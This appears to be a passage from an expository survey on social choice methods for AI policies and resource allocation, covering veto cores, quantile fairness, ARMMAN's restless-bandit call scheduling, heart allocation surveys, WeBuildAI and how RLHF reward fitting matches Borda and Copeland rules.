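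In the running example, B no longer survives once mixtures are allowed, because group 1 prefers five-sixths of the triangle to B and needs only about half to veto it. As ε shrinks, the algorithm's choice approaches returns of (5.90, 3.32) if group 1 cuts first and (6.08, 3.19) if group 2 does, so each group does slightly better by cutting last.

The veto core guarantees any single stakeholder a rank of about 1/n, which is only 0.08 with 12 stakeholders. It guarantees more to groups that agree, so if 70% of stakeholders have identical preferences, each of them gets a rank of about 0.7 or higher.

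### Quantile fairness

A policy is q-quantile fair if every stakeholder's rank for it is at least q. The idea comes from *Fair Division via Quantile Shares* (2023), a paper on dividing indivisible items that compares each person's bundle with what a random allocation would give her. Its main guarantee depends on the Erdős Matching Conjecture, an unproven claim about families of sets. Alamdari and colleagues obtain a guarantee twice as high for policies without relying on any conjecture.

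They prove that some policy always gives every stakeholder a rank of at least 1/e, or about 37%. This policy is the centroid, or centre of gravity, of the polytope. Since returns are linear in the occupancy measure, the policies that a stakeholder likes exactly as much as the centroid lie on a flat surface through it. Branko Grünbaum proved that any flat cut through the centroid of a convex body in d dimensions leaves at least (d/(d+1))^d of the volume on each side. That share is 4/9 for a triangle and falls towards 1/e as d grows. The side that the stakeholder likes less therefore contains at least 1/e of the policies. The argument applies to each stakeholder separately, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the number of stakeholders.

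In the running example, the centroid is the equal mixture of A, B and C. Group 2's rank for it is 0.445, barely above 4/9.

Alamdari and colleagues correctly add that no higher guarantee is possible in general, but the example in their proof doesn't establish this. In that example, each stakeholder likes a different action, and mixing the actions equally gives everyone a rank of at least 0.5, rising to about 0.63 when there are many actions. The proof works if each stakeholder dislikes a different action instead.

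The centroid does not depend on stakeholders' preferences, so a much better policy may exist. The max-quantile rule looks for the highest q for which some policy has a rank of at least q for every stakeholder. For a trial value of q, it computes the return that each stakeholder needs for a rank of q. A linear programme then checks whether any policy gives every stakeholder at least that return. If one does, the rule tries a higher q, and otherwise a lower one. This takes polynomial time, again given estimates of the volumes. In the running example, the rule selects roughly 25% A and 75% B, which both groups rank at 0.53.

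### Approval voting and Borda count

Under the approval rule, a stakeholder approves a policy if her rank for it is at least α, and the policy with the most approvals wins. For α up to 1/e, finding a winning policy is easy because every stakeholder approves the centroid. At α = 1, the rule becomes plurality voting, in which stakeholders approve only their ideal policies, and finding a winner becomes extremely hard.

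The proof starts from a network of points and lines. Each point becomes a stakeholder, and each line becomes a state in which the policy must favor one of the two stakeholders the line connects. A stakeholder gets her ideal policy only if it favors her in every such state, so two connected stakeholders can't both get theirs. The stakeholders who approve of the plurality winner therefore form the largest set of points with no lines between them. That set is known to be hard to approximate even roughly, so unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee much more than 1/√n of the maximum number of approvals for n stakeholders.

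A similar proof shows that the rule is NP-hard for any α above 7/8. It uses stakeholders who each want a particular action in each of two states. A policy ranks above 7/8 for such a stakeholder only if it takes each wanted action more than half the time, so every state becomes a yes-or-no choice, as in a logic puzzle. The proofs do not establish how hard the problem is when α is between 1/e and 7/8.

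A planner can represent each stakeholder's approval with one yes-or-no variable and pass the problem to a mixed-integer solver. The result depends heavily on α. In the running example, both groups approve the 25:75 mixture at α = 0.5. At α = 0.9, no policy gets more than one approval, so a policy that neglects group 1 ties with one that neglects group 2.

Borda count normally gives an option one point from each voter for every option that the voter ranks below it. The version for policies adds up the stakeholders' ranks, where a higher rank is better. The difficulty of finding the winner is unknown, though Alamdari and colleagues suspect that it is NP-hard. As a stakeholder's return rises, her rank tends to climb slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, and maximising a sum of such S-shaped curves is hard in general. If the best policy puts every stakeholder on the upper part of her curve,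 where it flattens, the problem is concave and easy to solve. Otherwise, Alamdari and colleagues divide the returns into steps and use a mixed-integer solver, which gives an approximate answer. The max-quantile policy is a fallback that always reaches at least about 37% of the best Borda score, because if every rank is at least q, the sum is at least q times its largest conceivable value.

The rules differ most in how much weight they give to a group's size. In an example from Chaudhury and colleagues, ten stakeholders must agree on a number x between 0 and 1. Nine get a return of 1 − x, so they want x to be low. The tenth wants x to be high, but her return is only x/9 until x reaches 0.9, then rises steeply to 1. The max-quantile and Borda rows below show the results of those rules for the same example.

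| Rule | x | Each of the nine gets | The tenth gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Egalitarian welfare | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Max-quantile | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Proportional veto core | about 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Borda | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Chaudhury and colleagues consider the veto core's result a strength, because one outlier shouldn't deprive the other nine stakeholders of most of what they could have. This argument is convincing if the tenth stakeholder is a device with noisy data, but less so if the tenth represents a village that depends on a high x.

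### The warehouse experiment

Alamdari and colleagues tested their rules on a simulation in which an inspector can visit at most one of five warehouses at each step. An unvisited warehouse may slip from normal to risky and then to an incident, with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8 at each stage. Each stakeholder cares about certain warehouses and loses between 100 and 250 points, multiplied by a random personal scale, for an incident at one of them. With five stakeholders, the largest possible scale is 20 times the smallest.

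The researchers estimated the ranks by sampling 500,000 random policies, which took up to two hours per problem on 20 processes. Each rule then ran in less than ten minutes. The results below are averages over ten random problems, with returns normalised so that each stakeholder's worst policy counts as 0 and her best as 1. A lower Gini index means a more equal outcome.

| Rule | Five stakeholders: Gini | Five: Nash welfare | Ten stakeholders: Gini | Ten: Nash welfare |
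| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utilitarian | 0.439 | 0.05 | 0.202 | 0.57 |
| Egalitarian | 0.286 | 0.22 | 0.213 | 0.47 |
| Approval, α = 0.8 | 0.123 | 0.52 | 0.135 | 0.67 |
| Approval, α = 0.9 | 0.079 | 0.53 | 0.126 | 0.67 |
| Borda | 0.023 | 0.54 | 0.103 | 0.68 |
| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.54 | 0.063 | 0.65 |

In the first case, each of the five stakeholders cares about a different warehouse. Max-quantile and Borda treat them almost equally, while the utilitarian rule nearly ignores one of them. In the second case, ten stakeholders care about random subsets of the warehouses. Max-quantile again has the lowest inequality, but all three voting rules have higher Nash welfare.

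The comparison puts the utilitarian and egalitarian rules at a disadvantage because they used the randomly scaled rewards, which made a stakeholder with a large scale look like someone with a great deal at stake. The experiment shows that these rules go wrong when the scales are meaningless, which follows from their definitions, but it doesn't show that ranks are the best remedy. Nash welfare also ignores scale, but the researchers used it only to measure the results and didn't test it as a rule. They could also have run the utilitarian and egalitarian rules on the normalised returns they used for scoring, which stay the same when rewards are rescaled or shifted.

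### What ranks leave out

A plain ballot can fail to reflect how good a policy is for each group. Suppose A, B and C are three separate candidates, and Borda gives two points for a first place and one for a second. Group 1 ranks them A, B, C and group 2 ranks them C, B, A, so all three tie on two points. They would still tie if B's returns were (8.9, 4.1), which is nearly ideal for both groups, or (4.3, 1.1), which is nearly the worst for both.

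Ranking by volume does better because it includes mixtures of policies, and a group's preference between B and a mixture of A and C gives information about how strongly the group feels. B's Borda score is then 0.17 + 0.94, or about 1.10, against 1 for both A and C, and no mixture scores higher than B. If B's returns were (8.9, 4.1), it would score 1.95, and if they were (4.3, 1.1), it would score only 0.05. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves a general version of this for policies that respond to a prompt, showing that if two reward functions rank all randomised policies identically, they differ only by a positive scale and a shift.

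Ranks therefore preserve the relative strength of each stakeholder's preferences and lose only the comparison between stakeholders. As a result, someone whose return can vary only between 4.99 and 5.01 has as much say as someone whose return varies between 0 and 9. If the first person really has almost nothing at stake, she has far too much influence. Alamdari and colleagues leave out only stakeholders who are completely indifferent, so she would still be counted.

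Ranks and normalised returns also share the weakness that options nobody would choose can affect the result. Suppose the planner adds a fourth action with returns of (4.2, −5). C is at least as good for both groups, so the new action is useless. But it is worse than A for group 2, which raises A's score above B's under both Borda and the sum of normalised returns.

### Listing the same action twice

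Volume also depends on how an engineer describes the actions. As a second example, take one state, two actions and two stakeholders. Stakeholder 1 gets a point only from action a, and stakeholder 2 only from action b. A policy is the probability y of taking b. All values of y from 0 to 1 carry equal weight, so stakeholder 2's rank is y and stakeholder 1's is 1 − y. The max-quantile rule makes the ranks equal by choosing y = 1/2.

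Now suppose the engineer lists action a twice, under two names. Nothing that can happen to either stakeholder has changed, but a policy now has three probabilities and the polytope is a triangle with b at one corner. The policies that take b with a probability above y form a smaller triangle at that corner. Its sides are 1 − y times as long as the original's, so it covers (1 − y)² of the area. These are the policies that stakeholder 1 likes less, so the ranks are

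stakeholder 1: (1 − y)²
stakeholder 2: 1 − (1 − y)²

They are equal when (1 − y)² = 1/2, so 1 − y = 1/√2, or about 0.71. The rule now takes action a 71% of the time and b 29%. With ten copies of a, the split would be about 93:7. The veto core shifts the same way because it also has to give both stakeholders a rank of about one half. Nash welfare stays at 50:50 however many copies there are.

This looks like an error when the copies are an accident of programming. But if the actions are phone calls to three women, two of them in group 1, the same arithmetic gives 71% of the calls to group 1. That is close to the group's two-thirds share of the women, and many people would find it fairer than 50:50. Whether two actions should count as one or two depends on what they represent, which the volume of the polytope doesn't capture.

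### Replacing volume with another measure

Chaudhury and colleagues note that their definition works with any finite measure, not just volume. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) builds on this idea to find a written statement that people with opposing views can accept, when a language model can generate an endless supply of candidates. It weights each statement by its probability under a chosen distribution, such as the model's own output. A coalition blocks a statement if its members all prefer a set of other statements whose total probability is high enough.

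Chooi and colleagues defend counting near-copies separately. Suppose a model writes 99 interchangeable neutral statements and one that insults a minority, and a slight majority prefers the insult. Under a voting rule that ignores copies, there are only two options, and the insult wins. Under the veto core, even a small minority can block the insult, because almost all of the probability is on statements the minority prefers. They also argue that rules that ignore exact copies are fragile, because similar statements can still change the result.

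They agree that equal weighting can be wrong. In one example, the options are the numbers from 0 to 1. Of 100 voters, 99 like only 0 and one likes only 1. Those two numbers have no volume, so the voters could end up vetoing both. The suggested remedy is to scale each voter's utilities to the same total, then give more weight to options with higher utility. This solves the example, but it requires numerical utilities, which the vote was supposed to make unnecessary. Chooi and colleagues say that voters must find the distribution broadly acceptable, so a planner who replaces volume with another distribution must get voters to accept it.

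Their algorithm would also work for policies, because it needs no volume calculations. It samples options, then repeatedly picks a random voter to remove her least favourite remaining option, until one is left. The bound requires a sample of about 10,800 options for a margin ε of 0.1 and 95% confidence, regardless of the number of voters.

Much smaller samples were enough in their experiments, which used a language model to simulate 100 voters and 100 statements on each of six political topics. Each rule saw only 20 of each. The researchers then measured the smallest ε at which the chosen statement would be in the core for everyone. These are the averages for the topic of abortion:

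| Rule | Average ε |
| --- | --- |
| Veto-based rule | 0.0008 |
| Borda | 0.0075 |
| Schulze (a majority rule based on pairwise contests) | 0.0108 |
| Random choice | 0.0609 |
| Plurality | 0.0865 |

The veto-based rule was bound to do well on a measure built from vetoes, so the order of the other rules is more informative. On all six topics, Borda came second and plurality did worse than a random choice. Borda is simple to explain and compute, so it may be a reasonable substitute for the veto-based rule, though simulated voters are weak evidence about real ones.

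*Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026) adds a parameter k to the veto core for ordinary ballots with m candidates. The parameter ranges from 1, where the core is based on plurality, to m, where it is Moulin's proportional veto core. A low k gives majorities more power and a high k gives minorities more protection, so officials who avoided a dispute over p could still have one over k.

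## Allocating scarce health resources and donated food

Once officials agree on a rule, they must apply it to particular people, such as when choosing which 46 of 2,252 mothers to phone this week. ARMMAN's calls in India are the best-documented case, with several field trials and three years of routine use. Researchers have also tried to build stakeholders' priorities into the allocation of health calls, donor hearts and donated food, but mostly in simulations.

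### Restless bandits and the index rule

SAHELI, the system that chose whom ARMMAN phoned, treats the weekly choice as a restless multi-armed bandit problem. The name refers to a gambler who faces many slot machines, or one-armed bandits, and can pull only a few arms at a time. Each woman is an arm, and the arms are "restless" because a woman may start or stop listening whether or not anyone phones her.

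Each woman is either engaging or not engaging in a given week. She has four probabilities of engaging the next week, one for each combination of her current state and whether she receives a call. The women affect one another only because they share a budget of K calls a week. But 2,252 women with two states each have 2^2252 combined states, and finding the best policy for such problems is generally intractable.

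In 1988 the mathematician Peter Whittle proposed a shortcut in which the planner evaluates each woman separately. Suppose the planner receives an extra reward for every week it doesn't phone a given woman. Her Whittle index is the reward at which phoning and not phoning are equally good, so it measures the value of calling her. Each week the planner phones the K women with the highest indices.

Suppose that Asha and Meera have both stopped listening, and each has a 10% chance of listening next week without a call. A call raises Asha's chance to 50% and Meera's to 70%. Once she is listening, Asha has a 90% chance of continuing each week and Meera a 30% chance, with or without a call. If each week counts 90% as much as the one before, the index is

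0.9 × (a − p) / (1 − 0.9 × (q − p))

where p is the chance of listening without a call, a the chance with one, and q the chance of continuing. This gives about 1.29 for Asha and 0.66 for Meera. Asha gets the call, even though it would be more likely to bring Meera back next week. Once back, Asha listens for ten weeks on average, and Meera for less than a week and a half.

Stakeholders' priorities affect the index through the rewards, because the index is proportional to the reward for a week of listening. If officials decide that a week of listening in Meera's group is worth 1.9 points, her index rises to 1.25 and Asha still gets the call. At 2 points, it rises to 1.32 and Meera gets the call. Officials can't easily predict which changes to the rewards will change who gets the call.

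The index rule also requires the total reward to be the sum of the women's individual rewards. Under Nash welfare, the value of a call to Meera would depend on how well the rest of her group was doing, so the planner could no longer treat the women separately.

### How SAHELI learned whom to phone

ARMMAN doesn't know any woman's four probabilities in advance. The first version of the system trained a neural network to predict them from what women reported when they registered, including age, education, income, phone ownership and number of children. It then computed the indices from the predictions. A later version used decision-focused learning, which trains the network to maximize the listening that its call list would produce, as estimated from past records, so an error in a woman's probabilities matters only if it changes who gets a call.

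Both versions can treat women with different incomes or schooling differently, even though the reward weights every woman equally. Eligibility rules can also exclude women before the system compares anyone's index. In a 2024 trial, a woman could get a call only if she had answered an automated message within the previous four weeks, which showed that her number still worked. This rule avoided wasted calls, but it also excluded women who had lost access to a phone for a month.

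### Results from the field trials

*Selective Intervention Planning using Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) reported that an early pilot, which used a model's predictions to decide whom to contact, improved engagement measures by 61.37%. Two larger trials then compared methods of choosing women. *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) first described one with 23,003 women over seven weeks. The other had 9,000 women, split equally into three groups, and six weeks of calls. Both measured engagement drops, which add up, week by week, how far the number of women listening had fallen since the start. Verma and colleagues give these results in their history of the project:

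| Trial | Method of choosing women | Reduction in drops compared with no calls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 23,003 women | Bandit, first version | 32% (p = 0.044) |
| 23,003 women | Each woman in turn | 5% (p = 0.74) |
| 9,000 women | Bandit, first version | 10% |
| 9,000 women | Bandit, decision-focused | 31% |

The evidence that the bandit beats making no calls is stronger than the evidence that it beats phoning women in turn. The second comparison had a p-value of 0.098, which Verma and colleagues count as significant, although it is above the usual threshold of 0.05. The effect also varied a lot between trials. The first version achieved 32% in one and 10% in the other.

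In the 9,000-woman trial, the decision-focused method selected 300 women a week and prevented 560 drops, or roughly one extra week of listening for every three calls scheduled. Those calls covered 10% of the group each week, but health workers can usually reach only 2–4%, so the percentage reduction might be smaller in routine use.

More listening is useful only if it improves health. Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Listenership*, randomly divided 34,453 women into two arms and ran the algorithm on both, but health workers phoned only the women it selected in one arm. The women it selected in the other arm served as the comparison. This is a sensible design, because the algorithm doesn't select typical women. (The reported number of calls is unclear. The paper gives a total of about 12,000, but its weekly figures add up to about 3,500.)

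Interviewers who didn't know which arm a woman belonged to later asked 23 questions about health and the programme. They called 3,024 women and completed 1,554 interviews. The published accounts highlight three questions:

| Question | Score without a call | Score with a call | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Are you taking iron tablets after delivery? | 0.234 | 0.283 | 0.098 |
| Are you still taking calcium pills? | 0.244 | 0.306 | 0.041 |
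| What was the baby's weight at birth? | 0.766 | 0.836 | 0.008 |

These results are encouraging but fairly weak. If the calls had no effect, about two of the 23 questions would still probably have p-values below 0.1. A standard correction for testing 23 questions (Bonferroni) would require a p-value below about 0.002, and none of the three is that low. Verma and colleagues also treat the question about birth weight as a test of what the mother knows, but the scoring key accepts only answers of 2.5 or more, presumably in kilograms, so a mother who correctly remembered a lighter baby would score zero.

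Dasgupta and colleagues also surveyed only those selected women who had answered the health worker's call, but they couldn't filter the comparison group in the same way because nobody had phoned it. Women who pick up the phone may be more attentive to begin with, and the Whittle index, which the researchers used to match the two groups, doesn't measure this. An earlier survey, *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions* (2024), included selected women whether or not they had answered, and found positive trends but no statistically significant effect. Because the control arm got no live calls, the 2025 study also can't show that choosing women with the algorithm worked better than choosing them another way would have.

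SAHELI was used until the project ended in summer 2025 and served more than 350,000 mothers. Verma and colleagues' history doesn't break the results down by income, education or age. About 90% of the women in the programme live below the international poverty line, so nearly all the benefit presumably went to poor women, but how it was shared among them is unknown.

### From a written request to a reward function

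In *Balancing Act*, Verma and colleagues try to give health workers control over that distribution. A worker types a request such as "Prioritize low-income beneficiaries and older beneficiaries". A language model, Gemini Pro, writes four reward functions, and a simulation estimates how much each group would listen under each one. The model picks the best as the starting point for the next four, and five rounds produce 20 candidates.

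*Balancing Act* leaves the final choice to a separate component, the adjudicator, whereas in the earlier system the language model made that choice too. The adjudicator treats the clauses as voters and the reward functions as candidates. For each clause, the language model writes another reward function for that clause alone, and a simulation uses it to measure how much each candidate improves on the default policy. The welfare function chosen by the user (utilitarian, Nash or egalitarian) then combines the clause scores to select the winner. In a version that needs less computation, the language model rates each candidate from 1 to 5 on each clause.

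The researchers tested 12 two-clause requests on 15 simulated groups of 2,100 women. Each request favoured women at the high or low end of two characteristics, chosen from age, income and education. The table shows the average percentage change in listening compared with the default policy, first for women in the most extreme bracket (such as the lowest of seven income brackets) and then for the three most extreme brackets together. "Sum" adds the changes for the two favoured groups, and "lower" is the smaller of the two.

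| Who makes the final choice | One bracket: sum | One bracket: lower | Three brackets: sum | Three brackets: lower |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language model (earlier system) | 6.2 | −5.3 | −8.7 | −7.7 |
| Adjudicator, utilitarian | 21.5 | 2.2 | −3.4 | −4.4 |
| Adjudicator, Nash | 20.6 | 2.1 | −4.4 | −4.9 |
| Adjudicator, egalitarian | 11.5 | 2.1 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| Adjudicator with 1–5 ratings, Nash | −0.7 | −9.9 | −10.5 | −8.1 |

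With simulated scores, the adjudicator clearly does better than leaving the choice to the language model. In the one-bracket results, however, the egalitarian rule gives up almost half of the combined gain without helping the group that gains less. It protects that group better when "low" and "high" cover three brackets. The researchers say the cheaper ratings also beat the earlier system, but with Nash welfare those ratings do worse on every measure in the table.

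Every figure in the three-bracket columns is negative, so women in the wider favoured groups listened less, on average, than if nobody had asked for priority. This is a reason for caution in using such a system. The reward functions seem to have moved calls to the most extreme bracket partly from the brackets next to it, although a health worker who typed "low-income" probably didn't mean only the poorest bracket.

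Asking the language model in plain words to avoid side effects didn't work. When the researchers added this request to the earlier system, the shift among other groups barely changed (from 0.30 to 0.28 on a measure of distance between distributions), and the gain for favoured groups fell from 6.8% to −0.3%. When the adjudicator scored the request as an extra clause, the shift fell from 0.32 to 0.10 and the gain rose from 13.1% to 15.4%.

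Verma and colleagues prove that if every score is within a factor α of its true value, the chosen function loses at most 1 − α² of the best welfare, which is 19% for α = 0.9. But the proof requires positive scores, and scores that measure change from the default policy can be negative. Unless someone shifts the scores first, Nash welfare could rank two losses of 10% above two gains of 5%, because the product of the losses is larger.

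The measures can also be wrong, since the same language model writes them. In one published example, the model was asked to focus on young mothers, but its reward function favoured women who had left school between the sixth and ninth grades.

### Asking people how to allocate donor hearts

In *Balancing Act*, one person writes the request and picks the welfare function. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) instead combines the priorities of many people to allocate donor hearts in the United States. The organisation that runs US transplants has asked people which patient attributes matter more, such as blood type or distance from the donor. Zilberstein and colleagues think this confuses means with ends, so they ask people to compare the results of whole allocation systems.

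In one question, option B gains 0.7 more years of life per heart than option A and has 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list, but gives 55 fewer transplants a year to people from disadvantaged areas. Each answer rules out some sets of weights on the system's six objectives. The program begins with up to 30 questions in which its current best estimate rates the two options about equally, so that either answer eliminates many possibilities. If more precision is needed, the person compares small samples from a list of millions of candidates, and the program discards those that the answers rule out.

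The 26 people who finished needed about 40 questions on average. Another 22 gave up, after about eight. These are the average weights:

| Objective | Average weight | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Years of life gained per heart | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Transplants within a year of joining the list | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Transplants for biologically hard-to-match patients | 0.10 | 0.16 |
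| Transplants for people from disadvantaged areas | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Short distance from donor to recipient | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The researchers trained an allocation policy to maximise the weighted total, using records from January to March 2019, and tested it in a simulation of the following nine months. It reached 95% of the score possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for the current US rules. However, a policy that simply gives each heart to the patient with the most years to gain reached 92% without asking anyone for their preferences.

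This is because the policies differed mainly in years of life gained. The current rules gained 4.5 years per heart and the new policy 10.1, which accounts for about nine-tenths of the difference in their scores. Survival on the waiting list had the second-highest weight but hardly affected the choice, because it was between 87.3% and 87.6% under every policy. The survey did make a difference for people from disadvantaged areas, whose transplant rate was 66.2% under the new policy, compared with 60.8% when only years of life counted.

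### Normalisation decides who has influence

People's answers do not determine the scale of their weights, just as behaviour does not determine the scale of a reward function, so anyone averaging the weights must first fix each person's scale.

Zilberstein and colleagues describe two ways to scale each person's weights, so that either the weights or their squares add up to 1. They call the two equivalent, which is true for one person but not for an average across people. Suppose one respondent cares only about years of life and another cares equally about all six objectives. If the weights add up to 1, the average weight on years of life is 58%. If their squares add up to 1, the second respondent's weights are about 0.41 each and total 2.45, while the first respondent's total 1. The average, rescaled to add up to 1, then puts only 41% on years of life. The change in scaling alone reduces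 the first respondent's share of the influence from 50% to 29%.

The range chosen for each objective has a similar effect. The study measured years of life on a scale from 5 to 22. If one respondent puts 80% of the weight on years of life and 20% on survival, and another does the reverse, the average is 50:50. With a range twice as wide for years of life, the same trade-offs would have given weights of about 89:11 and 33:67. Converted back to the original scale, their average would put 44% on years of life and 56% on survival.

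The reported percentages also depend on the zero point. If the scale for years of life started at 0 instead of 5, with each year worth the same as before, the current rules would reach about 73% of the best score instead of 66%.

No normalisation is neutral. Even if everyone has the same total weight, a patient waiting for a heart has no more say than a student with a passing interest. Zilberstein and colleagues acknowledge that the mean is only one possible method. Repeating the calculation with several normalisations would show whether the chosen policy changes.

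### Voting on where donated food should go

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) avoided the problem of scale by using votes. The project worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit whose volunteers carry surplus food from donors to organisations that distribute it. Someone has to decide which organisation gets each donation. Choosing the nearest one saves the volunteer time, but a more distant one may serve poorer people.

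Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the non-profit's staff each built a model of their own priorities. Participants could either compare pairs of possible recipients and let a program learn the weights, or write the scoring rule themselves. When a donation arrives, each model ranks the possible recipients, and Borda count combines the rankings into a list of recommendations.

The researchers report that taking part made the process seem fairer to participants and improved the distribution of donations. It also revealed inconsistencies in how staff had been making decisions. The evidence on distribution comes from applying the algorithm to past donations, so it doesn't show how donors and volunteers would have responded to the new destinations. (Later researchers have reused the participants' models as test data.)

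The four projects gave the people affected very different roles:

| Case | What ran in practice | Who set the priorities | Part played by those who needed help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAHELI | Weekly call lists, 2022–2025 | ARMMAN and the researchers | Could request a call, but no reported say in priorities |
| *Balancing Act* | Nothing, simulation only | The user, represented in the tests by the researchers | None reported |
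| Heart allocation | A survey, with the policy only simulated | 26 people from academic communities, on six objectives chosen by the researchers with clinical advice | No patient group reported |
| *WeBuildAI* | Model-building with stakeholders, tested on past donations | Participants, under a voting rule chosen by the researchers | Recipient organisations took part, but not the people who eat the food as a separate group |

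Consulting the people affected need not be expensive. ARMMAN's interviewers completed 1,554 long phone surveys with mothers, and could have asked them who should get calls first.

### Whether people give the same answers twice

All these consultation methods assume that people's answers will still represent them later. In the heart study, each person answered ten extra questions right after the main survey, and the learned weights predicted 75.8% of those answers. This shows some consistency within a single session, but not whether it lasts over weeks or months.

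In *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked participants the same questions about which of two patients should receive a kidney, in ten sessions over two weeks. In controversial cases, participants changed their answers about 10–18% of the time on average, and more often when they found the decision difficult. Keswani and colleagues (2025) also found, in 20 interviews about kidney allocation, that people could change their opinions.

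Some of this instability would cancel out in a large group, but this group had only 26 people. The average weight on hard-to-match patients was 0.10, and the spread of answers implies a margin of error of about 0.06 either way, before allowing for anyone changing their mind. A model such as those in *WeBuildAI* also casts votes on a person's behalf after they have given their answers, so a judgment made on one afternoon can influence thousands of later decisions.

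Unstable answers matter only if they change the decision. Researchers could survey the same people again a month later, compute a policy from each set of answers, and compare who gets help. In the heart study, the two policies might well be similar, because years of life dominated the result. They would probably differ more where the candidate policies perform similarly on every objective except the ones people disagree about.

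## What pooled human feedback does with disagreement

The food-rescue project built separate models of its stakeholders' priorities, which is feasible when few people take part. A chatbot can have millions of users. Its developers usually ask a much smaller group to compare pairs of answers, and then merge the comparisons into one dataset. If the dataset doesn't record who made each comparison, developers can't tell from it whether two people disagreed or one person changed her mind.

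Such comparisons are most useful for questions that have no correct answer. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* contrasts maths problems and software tests, which have correct answers, with choosing the better of two poems about a goldfish. People will disagree about the poems even if they read them carefully.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with a language model that can already write answers. The language model is the policy, the user's prompt is the state, and each possible answer is an action. Training then has three steps:

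1. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer.
2. A program fits a reward model, which gives each answer y a number r(y). It uses the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that people prefer y to z with probability σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Equal rewards mean a 50% chance, and a lead of 1 means 73%. The program picks the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable.
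3. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to earn more reward, minus a penalty for drifting away from the base model it started from.

The penalty is λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its old probability times exp(r/λ), where r is the answer's reward. Suppose 60% of people prefer y to z, which makes y's reward higher by about 0.41, and the base model writes each half the time. The trained model writes y 60% of the time with λ = 1 and 98% of the time with λ = 0.1, so in the second case it writes the answer that 40% of people prefer only 2% of the time.

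The two figures also depend on how often the base model wrote each answer. If it wrote y only 10% of the time, they would be 14% and 86%. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) regard the penalty's influence as a bias in the method itself, which in extreme cases leads to "preference collapse", in which minority preferences almost disappear.

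### Why the rewards follow the Borda count

The second step looks like a measurement of quality, but it is also a voting rule. An answer's Borda score is the probability that a random person prefers it to a random answer to the same prompt, where a comparison with itself counts as half a win. Suppose the developer has unlimited data and the reward model can give each answer any number. One answer then gets a higher reward than another exactly when its Borda score is higher. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the key equation back to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results. The proof has three steps:

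1. Imagine raising r(y) slightly and leaving the other rewards alone. For each rival z, this improves the fit if people choose y over z more often than the model predicts, and worsens it if they choose y less often. The size of the effect is the actual rate minus the predicted rate, weighted by how often z comes up.
2. At the best fit, no such change can help, so these effects must cancel out. The actual average win rate of y, which is its Borda score, therefore equals the predicted one: Borda(y) = average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)).
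3. The right-hand side is the same increasing function of the reward for every answer. A higher reward therefore goes with a higher Borda score, and the reverse.

Suppose people rank three answers as follows:

| Share of people | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 41% | X | Y | Z |
| 10% | X | Z | Y |
| 49% | Y | Z | X |

If the answers come up equally often, Y wins 69.5% of its comparisons with the other two, X wins 51% and Z wins 29.5%. Y gets the highest reward even though a majority prefers X. Many people would welcome this, since 49% put X last and only 10% put Y last. Halpern and colleagues mention the usual complaint that Borda favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

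The result also depends on how often Z comes up, although nobody ranks Z first. If Z makes up less than 2.5% of the answers that people compare, and X and Y are equally common, X gets the highest reward. A language model that often rewords Z could therefore change the winner. One remedy is to give less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but then someone has to define closeness, much as someone had to choose a measure when voting over policies.

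Real reward models can't give every answer its own number, because they have to score answers that nobody has compared. Suppose a very crude model's reward must be a fixed multiple of an answer's level of detail. Three answers have levels 0, 1 and 10. Everyone likes the third best and prefers the first to the second. The best fit rewards detail, because that predicts both comparisons with the third answer, so it ranks the second answer above the first. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that Bradley–Terry and many similar methods can overrule a unanimous preference in this way. Their analysis uses rewards that are linear in fixed features, and later researchers extended it to richer models. A large neural network that learns its own features is less likely to make such a crude mistake, though the proof doesn't establish how often it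 happens.

### Reducing the labels to a majority vote

Some developers collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent deployments do this deliberately and treat the size of the majority as noise. Their examples include *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback* (2020) and *Constitutional AI* (2022), though developers may have changed how they handle disagreement since then. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* claims more broadly that developers usually combine conflicting preferences implicitly or not at all.

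Majority labels change the voting rule. Every win rate becomes 0 or 1, so an answer's Borda score now counts the majority contests it wins. Social choice theorists call this the Copeland rule. In the example, X beats both Y and Z by 51% to 49%, so it comes first however often Z appears. Y's 90% victory over Z counts no more than X's narrow ones. (The majority's choices here form a consistent order, so the best fit pushes the rewards apart without limit. The developer has to stop training early or penalise large rewards.)

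Small panels produce a mixture of the two rules. If 60% of people prefer one answer, it wins the vote of a three-person panel about 65% of the time. With a 101-person panel, it wins about 98% of the time, which is close to a pure Copeland rule.

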